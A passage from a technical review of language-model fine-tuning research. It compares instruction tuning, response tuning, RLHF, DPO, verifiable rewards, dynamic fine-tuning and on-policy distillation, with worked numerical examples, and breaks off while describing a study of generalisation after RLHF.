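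One possible reason for this success is that some responses repeat the request, so the model still sees some instructions during training. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that just under 10% of LIMA's responses start by rephrasing the request. When they removed most of this rephrasing, OLMo still won 43.3% of comparisons.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) repeated the test with newer models, three datasets and human judges. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 805 requests. The last three columns show which method's answer the judges found more helpful in direct comparisons.

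| Source of responses | Acceptable after instruction tuning | Acceptable after response tuning | Instruction tuning better | Tie | Response tuning better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 99% | 97% | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| Dolly | 96% | 87% | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| LIMA | 93% | 87% | 13% | 82% | 5% |

The judges rejected 95% of the untuned model's answers. Where instruction tuning did better than training on responses alone, An and colleagues found that its answers often had a format that suited the request better. Training on full instruction-response pairs may therefore help a model choose among the formats it has learned. The difference was not always small. After training on the Alpaca data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.0% on GSM8K with instructions and 43.6% without them.

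Response-tuned models could also learn to refuse dangerous requests. An and colleagues added refusals to the LIMA responses, leaving out the requests that had prompted them. Models trained on this data refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on request-response pairs, and the two did not differ substantially in how often they refused harmless requests. To do this, a model has to tell from the request whether to refuse. The refusals in the training data helped somewhat, because each one explained which safety rule applied.

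#### Why responses alone can be enough

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models can already match requests to answers but give too little probability to answers of any kind. To check this, they took an instruction with its response, along with a response to some other instruction, and tested whether

p(own response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

This held 80.4% of the time for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, so instruction tuning did not improve the matching in either model.

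An example with invented numbers shows how response tuning could make use of this. Suppose a base model is asked for a tiramisu recipe and gives probability 0.9 to a list of further requests, 0.01 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.001 to an omelette recipe. If response tuning multiplies the weight of both recipes by 1,000, the three weights become 0.9, 10 and 1. The tiramisu recipe then has about 84% of the total, although training never showed the model which recipe belonged to which request.

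### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows the model a broad range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed that range too, by fine-tuning each model on a single kind of task with 374 to 1,000 examples. They then compared each model with one trained on the full LIMA data.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B, win rate | OLMo 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
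| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could explain in prose how US states got their names. The narrow training mainly affected responses to requests that resembled the training data. A model trained on mathematics problems answered similar problems in the style of its training data, but on most other requests the only sign of that training was that its answers tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions did.

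These results are hard to explain by answer form alone, since a poem is the wrong form for nearly every other request. They fit elicitation better, because several quite different changes seem to be enough to make a base model answer. The exception was the models trained on chess, which replied to almost everything with a list of moves, perhaps because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves, making the start of a response very predictable.

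To find out how simple a sufficient change could be, Hewitt and colleagues wrote one by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token w, given the text so far x, by a probability from a small set of rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules make the end of the response gradually more likely, penalise tokens that the response already contains, and change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For instance, they make "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model often used these words to refuse requests.

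With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons without any further training, about as many as the best narrowly trained Llama model. Dropping any one rule reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. Because the rules are the same for every request, the relevant content in the answers must have come from the base model. However, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the rules on a separate set of requests.

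A win rate of 24% is also far below the 50% expected of equally good models, and the opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 1,000 examples. Narrow training and simple rules can make a model answer, but its answers are still much worse than those of an instruction-tuned model.

### How quickly generalisation appears

If training mostly elicits existing abilities, performance on unseen tasks should improve early. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, tracked Llama 2 7B on unseen tasks throughout fine-tuning. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the model's scores for matching the reference answers rose from about 15 to over 35 in ten steps, or 160 training examples. On all three collections they tried, the loss on unseen tasks reached its minimum within 50 steps.

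This seems to conflict with the gains that Longpre and colleagues found from training on more than 1,800 tasks. But 160 randomly drawn examples can come from nearly as many different tasks, so the early rise does not show that a few tasks are enough. The measures also differ: much of a jump from 15 to 35 could come from learning the form of the answers, as in Kung and Peng's experiments, while Longpre and colleagues measured accuracy on exam questions.

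He and colleagues also found that the order of the training data mattered. When they grouped the examples by task, the loss on some unseen tasks dropped suddenly partway through training. They traced these drops to training examples that closely resembled the test examples, and found that showing the model such examples early improved generalisation. They conclude that the generalisation is not truly zero-shot, because it depends on individual training examples being similar to the test examples, even when the tasks have different names.

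Similarity between training and test tasks is consistent with all three explanations. A similar training example might teach the model the form of the answer, bring out a relevant skill it already has, or teach it how to interpret a certain kind of request. Similarity also helps explain why adding varied tasks is useful, because a larger collection is more likely to contain something close to what the test requires.

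### Why instructions mattered for FLAN

The response tuning results seem to conflict with FLAN's test, in which a model trained without instructions did much worse on held-out tasks. Both findings can be true because the experiments differed in several ways.

FLAN's version without instructions kept the inputs, so a training example might contain two sentences and the answer "no", with nothing to indicate whether the task was inference or paraphrase. This trains a model to guess the task from the form of the input, which prepares it poorly for following instructions. Response tuning removes the whole prompt, so it doesn't teach the model to answer inputs that lack instructions.

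The answers also differed in how much information they gave about the instruction. Many tasks share the answer "no", but a page about cooking an omelette shows fairly clearly what someone asked for. The score of Kadasi and colleagues measures the importance of the instruction, which can vary even within one dataset. Removing the right instruction has little effect when the output would fit several instructions, but a much larger effect when the instruction determines what the output should be.

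Scoring also matters, because an answer to the wrong question usually gets no credit on a classification task, while a judge comparing two open-ended replies may see only a small difference between a good format and a slightly worse one.

#### What base models have already read

FLAN also used a base model from 2021, whereas the response-tuning experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have increasingly added instruction data to pretraining, so a recent "base" model may already have had some instruction tuning. An and colleagues also point out that ordinary pretraining data include question-and-answer threads from Stack Exchange, from which a model could learn how responses relate to requests.

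Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining. Its results were close to those of Llama 2, which may have been pretrained on such data. Response tuning can therefore work without deliberately added instruction data. But OLMo was trained on large amounts of web text, which includes people asking and answering questions.

Response tuning thus removes instructions from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. Its results support the view that fine-tuning elicits abilities the model already has, but one of those may be the ability to recognise a task from an instruction, learned in pretraining. Response tuning a base model pretrained on text without requests and replies would test this, but none of these studies used such a model.

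### Changes inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone how training produces its effect, so they have also compared the internals of models before and after fine-tuning. A language model is a stack of layers that represent each token as a list of numbers, called activations. In each layer, an attention component adds information from earlier tokens to each token's activations, and a feed-forward component then transforms each token's activations separately.

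A difference between the two versions is correlated with the change in behaviour but may not have caused it. To test for a cause, researchers have to intervene, for instance by disabling a component and measuring how the behaviour changes.

#### Attention and feed-forward components

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token influenced the output, and developed ways to interpret the patterns in attention and feed-forward layers. According to Ren and Wang's summary in *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that tuning adjusts attention to capture relationships relevant to the instruction and shifts feed-forward representations towards users' tasks.

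This fits the task-reading explanation, since a model that reads instructions should give weight to the words that state the task. However, the evidence is correlational, and greater attention to instructions could help the model identify the task or only recognise that it should start an answer.

#### Sparse features

The size of the internal change depends on how researchers measure it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on inference, mathematics, refusals and software tool use. The first measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, and it stayed at 0.96 or above in all the layers tested.

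Chopra then analysed the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features, many of them interpretable, from a large dictionary. The change was much greater by this measure. After training on inference, feature similarity was 0.874 in layer 7 and only 0.557 in layer 22 of 26. Some of the affected features had no apparent connection to the task.

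A small change in activations can therefore be a large change in meaning, so similar activations are not enough reason to call SFT superficial. But the dictionary came from the original model and may describe a fine-tuned model less accurately, which would exaggerate the difference. Chopra also moved the original activations in the direction of the change and counted the features that switched on or off. This did not test how the model's answers would change, so it does not show which features affect behaviour. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the study describes further training on narrow tasks, not how a base model first learns to follow instructions.

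#### Layers

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. None of the SFT versions had been through preference training. In the largest model, a measure of similarity between the two versions' activations stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, the parameters of the last layers also changed most.

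The last layers turn the model's internal state into predictions of the next token, so almost any change in behaviour should show up there, including one that starts in earlier layers. A change near the output is therefore weak evidence for the answer-form explanation.

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried two interventions. They first swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Swapping layers can provide causal evidence, but these effects are too small to show where instruction following comes from, and MMLU is a poor test of instruction following.

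They then fine-tuned only some of the layers using LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters to a model and leaves the original ones fixed. For OLMo 2 7B, training one block between the middle and bottom layers gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for training all layers. For the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. The layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning were evidently not the best to train for mathematics. But the best block differed from model to model, and choosing the highest score among several blocks makes the advantage look larger.

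#### Repeated words

Ren and Wang found a difference between base and instruction-tuned models that is hard to describe as a difference in style. They had 15 models from five families classify nouns as living or nonliving, showing each noun four times. They measured how much repeating a noun increased the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

Repetition helped every base model, and the benefit was the same whether 1 or 15 other words separated the repetitions. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the benefit was smaller and usually faded as the gap grew. In two instruction-tuned models, including the largest Qwen 2.5 model, repetition made the correct answer less likely.

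Ren and Wang then disabled attention heads (separate units within an attention component) that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word. This sharply reduced the effect of repetition in base models but not in instruction-tuned ones, which is causal evidence that only the base models depended on those heads for this effect. The experiment does not show that SFT produced the difference, because some of the tuned models had also had preference training. It also does not connect the heads to following instructions.

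## How does learning from feedback differ from learning from demonstrations?

A demonstration gives the model one response to imitate. Feedback assigns scores to responses, usually ones the model wrote, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods raise or lower the probabilities of tokens, so their updates can be compared directly.

### RLHF step by step

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained with SFT. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), SFT gives reinforcement learning a robust initial policy. One team instead started from a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but did not compare the two starting points.

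The next step is to train the reward model. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which a person preferred response y₁ to response y₂, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns the difference in scores into a probability that the person prefers y₁. If the scores are 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If they are the wrong way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

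Only differences between scores affect this loss, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of those of other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model could hardly have been much more accurate.

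In the last step, the policy π generates responses and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. In the second, π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that people ranked. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce unusual responses that score highly but that people would dislike.

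The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second part does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

Suppose someone asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the reference model can give only three responses. Response A, "Jane Austen", is wrong and has a reward of 0. Response B, "George Eliot", and response C, "Mary Ann Evans, under the name George Eliot", are both right and have a reward of 1. The table shows the best policy for several values of β.

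| Policy | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

B stays three times as likely as C in every row because they have the same reward. The optimum only reweights the reference model's responses, so a response that the reference model would never give has probability zero under every setting.

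A real model has too many possible responses for anyone to calculate Z(x). Developers therefore approach the optimum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy in small steps. OpenAI did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each step can change the policy.

### Verifiable rewards and DPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. A common way to reduce noise in the training updates is to generate several responses to a prompt and subtract from each reward the average reward of the others, which gives the response's advantage. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns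 0. If one response in four is correct, its advantage is 1 and each wrong response has an advantage of −1/3. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the preference loss cancels the extra term, because both responses have the same prompt. The loss then depends only on how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the other, compared with the reference model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a classification problem over pairs of responses. Basic DPO uses a fixed dataset and needs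 no sampling during training.

### The same model under both updates

Suppose a person's demonstration for the *Middlemarch* question is C. For simplicity, we can treat each response as a single token with its own score. SFT raises C's score by 1 minus C's probability and lowers every other response's score by that response's probability.

A policy gradient is the direction of change in the scores that raises the average reward fastest. For response k, it is

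pₖ (rₖ − average reward)

The average reward is 0.4 because the model gives a right answer 40% of the time. The table leaves out the KL penalty, which is zero when training starts from the reference model. The last two columns show what the probabilities would be after one step if the scores changed by exactly these amounts.

| Response | Reward | Probability | SFT update | Expected policy-gradient update | After SFT | After policy gradient |
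|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.24 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.18 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.06 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

SFT pushes B down, although B is right, because the loss doesn't distinguish it from A. The policy gradient pushes both right answers up, and it pushes B three times as much as C because the model produces B three times as often.

SFT still makes more progress in this one step. It raises the total probability of a right answer from 0.40 to 0.59, while the policy gradient raises it to 0.50. A demonstration supplies a right answer, but reinforcement learning can't reinforce one until the model produces it.

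### Who writes the responses

The policy-gradient column shows an average over many samples. In practice, each update depends on which response the model gives. If it gives C, the update is (−0.36, −0.18, +0.54), which is the SFT update multiplied by 0.6. Both methods therefore move the model in the same direction for a good response, but they differ in where the responses come from and how much weight each one gets.

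Reinforcement learning relies on the model's own responses, so it works poorly when the model almost never succeeds. If C were the only right answer and had a probability of 0.001, the model would need about 1,000 attempts on average to find it, whereas an SFT example would give C's score the largest possible push. Some developers combine the methods for this reason. Yu and colleagues describe systems that use SFT on prompts where every attempt fails and reinforcement learning on prompts the model can sometimes solve.

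Feedback has an advantage over demonstrations when good responses are hard to write but easy to recognise. A contractor who could not write a good sonnet may still be able to pick the better of two, so training on these choices can make a model write better than the contractor.

### What bad responses contribute

If the model in the example gives the wrong answer, A, the policy-gradient update is (−0.16, +0.12, +0.04), which lowers the score of A and raises the scores of the other two answers. SFT on demonstrations doesn't learn from such mistakes, because they never appear in its data.

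Leaving out bad responses also avoids one way that training can fail. If a fixed dataset includes a response with a negative weight, training can keep lowering that response's log-probability without limit, which can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that this cannot happen with only positive examples, because the objective then has an upper bound. However, using only positive examples keeps the policy closer to the source of the data, which limits its progress until someone collects new responses. Negative weights are less dangerous when the model generates fresh responses throughout training, because it soon stops producing the ones that training has made unlikely.

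Supervised methods can also be extended to learn from failures. Yu and colleagues describe such a method, RIFT, which gives every correct reasoning trace the same positive reward and every incorrect trace the same negative reward.

### Credit for individual tokens

In SFT, a 1,000-token demonstration gives the model a correction at each of its 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning often gives the whole response a single reward and applies the same advantage to every token. If a solution reaches the right answer after a pointless detour, the detour gets as much credit as the useful steps. When only the last line is wrong, training also makes the correct lines before it less likely. These errors tend to average out over many samples, but the signal is much noisier than in SFT.

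Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, argue that shared credit can also be useful. They divide a reasoning model's behaviour into writing candidate solutions, which may take hundreds of tokens, and deciding whether to stop or try again, which takes only a few. A single shared advantage gives both the same weight, whereas SFT losses and KL penalties add up token by token, so long solutions dominate the total and the decisions have little influence. This could explain an earlier result they cite, in which models trained by SFT fluently wrote phrases such as "Let me recheck" but changed a wrong answer to a right one only 3% to 5% of the time, regardless of how many such corrections the training data contained.

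The argument is not conclusive, because a policy gradient is also a sum over tokens, and most of those tokens also come from solutions. A simpler explanation is that SFT data shows the model corrections of mistakes it didn't make, while reinforcement learning rewards it for correcting its own.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Maximising the probability of demonstrations is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(data ‖ π), where π is the policy. This divergence averages over responses in the data, so it heavily penalises a policy that gives a very low probability to anything a demonstrator wrote. RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy. This averages over the policy's own responses, so it heavily penalises producing responses that π* makes very unlikely.

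This matters when a model cannot match its target exactly. Suppose the target gives a probability of 0.495 to each of two good answers to a question, and 0.01 to a muddled mixture of the two. A model with limited capacity can either spread its probability evenly over all three or concentrate it on one good answer.

| Available policy | Good answer 1 | Mixture | Good answer 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
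|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the policy that covers both good answers, even though it produces the muddled answer a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the policy that nearly always gives a good answer but has lost most of its variety. A model flexible enough to match the target would reach the same policy with either objective.

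Swamy and colleagues point out that RLHF minimises a forward KL divergence when fitting the reward model to people's choices, and a reverse one only in the reinforcement learning step.

### Errors that compound

SFT doesn't train the model on its own mistakes. This problem, called exposure bias, matters more in long responses. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each token of straying from the kind of text in the demonstrations, it has a 63% chance of straying at least once in a 1,000-token response. It then has to continue from text that it may not have been trained to continue.

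In a classic result from imitation learning, a model that makes an error with probability ε at each step while following the demonstrator's path can, in the worst case, make a total number of errors over T steps that grows in proportion to εT². If the model also learns the right action in situations that its own behaviour leads to, the total grows only in proportion to εT. Reinforcement learning covers these situations because it trains on the model's own text, but it supplies a reward instead of the right action.

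The result comes from problems such as driving, where a car that drifts can steer back. Swamy and colleagues doubt that it applies to language models, which can add tokens but not delete them. A model that writes out its reasoning can recover by noting a mistake and starting again, so the result probably applies better to long reasoning than to short answers.

### SFT as a policy gradient

The contrast between the methods is less sharp than it first appears. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. If y* is the demonstration and the model samples its own responses y, then

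∇ log π(y* | x) = E[ (1 / π(y | x)) × reward(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where the reward is 1 if y matches y* exactly and 0 otherwise. The left side is the SFT update. The right side is a policy gradient in which each response has an extra weight of 1/π.

In the *Middlemarch* example, if C earned a reward of 1 and the other answers earned 0, the average reward would be 0.1 and the policy-gradient update would be (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09). C has a probability of 0.1, so its weight is 1/0.1 = 10. Multiplying the update by 10 gives (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), which is the SFT update.

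SFT can be rewritten as reinforcement learning with a weight that becomes very large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for much of SFT's poor generalisation. But the model also samples unlikely responses less often, which cancels the effect of the weight, so the push on a target token's score never exceeds 1. The rewriting does show that SFT pushes much harder towards unlikely responses than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

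#### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues remove the extra weight by multiplying each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token, a method they call dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). DFT has the same gradient as the −p objective, which helps when the base model is already strong in the subject. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged the models' accuracy on five tests.

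| Base model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

Wu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions. The model scored 35.4 with DFT, 24.0 with ordinary SFT on the same kind of data, and 32.0 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The comparison covers one small model with one set of training settings, so it does not show that DFT can generally replace reinforcement learning.

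On the factual questions in Natural Questions, however, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and an unfamiliar fact consists of such tokens.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the theory behind DFT. The derivation applies to the probability of a whole response, but the successful version of DFT weights each token separately. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses, as the derivation suggests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.8, no better than before training. They attribute this to the tiny probabilities of long responses, which leave almost no training signal. DFT's success may therefore come more from giving little weight to surprising tokens than from imitating reinforcement learning.

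Later work has built on DFT. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) call it a promising middle ground in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, but found it unstable outside certain kinds of reasoning. Yu and colleagues note that probability alone cannot distinguish a difficult but essential reasoning step from a badly chosen word. Some newer methods therefore also measure how uncertain the model is among the alternatives.

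### SFT on filtered data

The methods also produce more similar results when developers select the demonstrations by quality. If the model in the *Middlemarch* example generates many responses and a filter keeps only the correct ones, B and C remain in a ratio of three to one. SFT on these responses gives probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, which is also the RLHF optimum as β approaches zero.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general connection. They write the average reward of a new policy π in terms of responses from the policy that generated the data, π_data, and use the fact that a positive number z is never less than 1 + log z:

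E_data[ (π / π_data) × reward ] ≥ E_data[ reward × log π ] + constant

The left side is the objective of reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the right side is the objective of SFT on filtered data, apart from the constant. Raising the SFT objective therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. This bound gets looser as the new policy moves away from the old one.

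Qin and Springenberg give a small example in which SFT on successful attempts does worse than reinforcement learning. One lever pays out half of the time and another always does. Someone picks levers at random, and a filter keeps only the attempts that paid out. The better lever appears twice as often as the other in the filtered data, so SFT learns to choose it two-thirds of the time. This raises the share of attempts that pay out from 75% to 83%, but reinforcement learning would learn to choose the better lever every time. The filter removes the failures, which are the only evidence that the first lever is unreliable. A reasoning model makes a similar choice between a method that it always carries out correctly and one that it gets right half of the time.

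They fix this by weighting each example by how much more likely it is under a recent copy of the model than under the original policy. In the lever example, this recovers the best strategy. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 selected reasoning traces. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same traces, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The gain was 3.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 0.4 points on MATH500, another mathematics test. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the same framework to prove that DFT gives a tighter bound than SFT.

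Other methods mix the two kinds of learning from the start. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* examines a reward equal to the log-probability of a reference answer after the model has written its own reasoning. The gradient combines a policy gradient for the reasoning with an SFT term for the answer. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from demonstrations. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that this kept a model's responses more diverse than ordinary SFT did while maximising task performance, even with a fixed dataset.

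### Why reinforcement learning still helps

If the methods are so closely related, it is not obvious why the extra work of training a reward model and sampling responses would help. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and direct training on the same preferences produce the same policy. The conditions include perfect optimisation and reward models that can represent exactly the same preferences as policies. Sampling from the policy cannot add information about what people want, because the reward model that scores the samples was trained only on the original preferences.

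In practice, sampling helped when Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version trained on the original preference pairs. The online version generated 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, human preferences and training settings, but the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

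They propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a good, simple rule for judging summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that do well under such rules. A policy trained directly on preferences, as in DPO, has to learn the more complicated skill of writing from the same data. In support of this, separate reward models predicted unseen preferences more accurately than policies trained with DPO did.

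If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When summaries could be only two words long, online training gained about 1 point. When the reward was how much wording a summary shared with a reference summary, which a judge cannot measure without knowing the reference, online training gained nothing. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that more samples make optimisation easier, because nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the result.

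These experiments compare two ways of learning from preferences, and neither method trained on demonstrations alone after the initial SFT. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to SFT, but the summarisation experiments did not test this.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, which Xiaomi used to merge its specialist models, takes its responses from the student, as reinforcement learning does, but has a target for every token, as SFT does. The targets are a teacher model's probabilities, and training reduces

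Σₜ KL(π_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where the student generated the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Because the student's distribution comes first, this is a reverse KL divergence. If the student makes a mistake early on, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from that mistake, which an ordinary demonstration cannot do.

In the *Middlemarch* example, suppose a teacher gives A a probability of 0.1 and B and C 0.45 each. The update to the student's scores is (−0.59, +0.36, +0.23). It lowers the wrong answer's score almost as much as SFT does, but raises the scores of both right answers.

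| Method | Who writes the responses | Source of the signal | Signal for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | The demonstration | Yes |
| DPO, basic form | Any source, before training | Which of two responses is better | No |
| RLHF and RLVR | The model being trained | A reward model or an automatic check | Usually not |
| On-policy distillation | The model being trained | A teacher's probabilities | Yes |

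The method needs a teacher that is good at the task and whose token probabilities are available. A service that returns only text can supply demonstrations for SFT but not these probabilities. The student is trained to match the teacher, whereas a reward can favour responses better than any the teacher would give.

### InstructGPT's results

OpenAI published the first direct comparison of SFT and RLHF on general instructions in its 2022 InstructGPT paper. Contractors compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. The table shows how often they preferred InstructGPT's response to another model's. All the models have 175 billion parameters.

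| Other model | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on OpenAI's demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN data | 78% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 data | 79% |

The third row shows the effect of feedback alone, because InstructGPT began as that SFT model. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

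The FLAN and T0 versions also won fewer than a third of their comparisons with the SFT model, although each was trained on about a million examples, far more than the SFT model. They did better than GPT-3 without examples and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the narrow range of academic tasks, few of which resemble customers' mostly open-ended requests. Since all three models learned by SFT, this part of the gap comes from the data, not the training method.

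The contractors who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might only have learned their tastes. OpenAI checked this with a second group who had produced none of the data, and this group's preferences were similar to the first's.

The comparison still favours RLHF in one respect, because InstructGPT was trained on the demonstrations and on rankings for another 33,000 prompts, while the SFT model was trained only on the demonstrations. The 73% therefore measures the value of adding feedback to demonstrations. It does not show how the two methods would compare if OpenAI had put the same amount of human work into each.

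## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning often does better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on unfamiliar tests when both use the same narrow set of training prompts. The gap mostly closes when the SFT data contain more varied prompts, worked reasoning or many responses to each prompt. However, in the comparison where the two methods' results were closest, most of the SFT responses came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

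A method can generalise better in two senses. It can score higher on unfamiliar inputs, or its score can drop less between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If one model falls from 60% to 50% and another from 40% to 35%, the first still scores higher, but the second has the smaller drop. Most of the studies in this dispute used automatic checks to set the reward, so their results may not apply to RLHF, where the reward is based on human preferences.

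### Human preferences and new inputs

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, mainly with LLaMA 7B. RLHF and best-of-16 both used a reward model fitted to human preferences. Best-of-16 draws 16 responses from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so it uses human preferences without reinforcement learning.

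They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models on three sets of requests. One set came from the same process as the training data, and another was AlpacaEval, a mixture from several public sources. The third and hardest set had requests with several steps that often built on each other. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference response.

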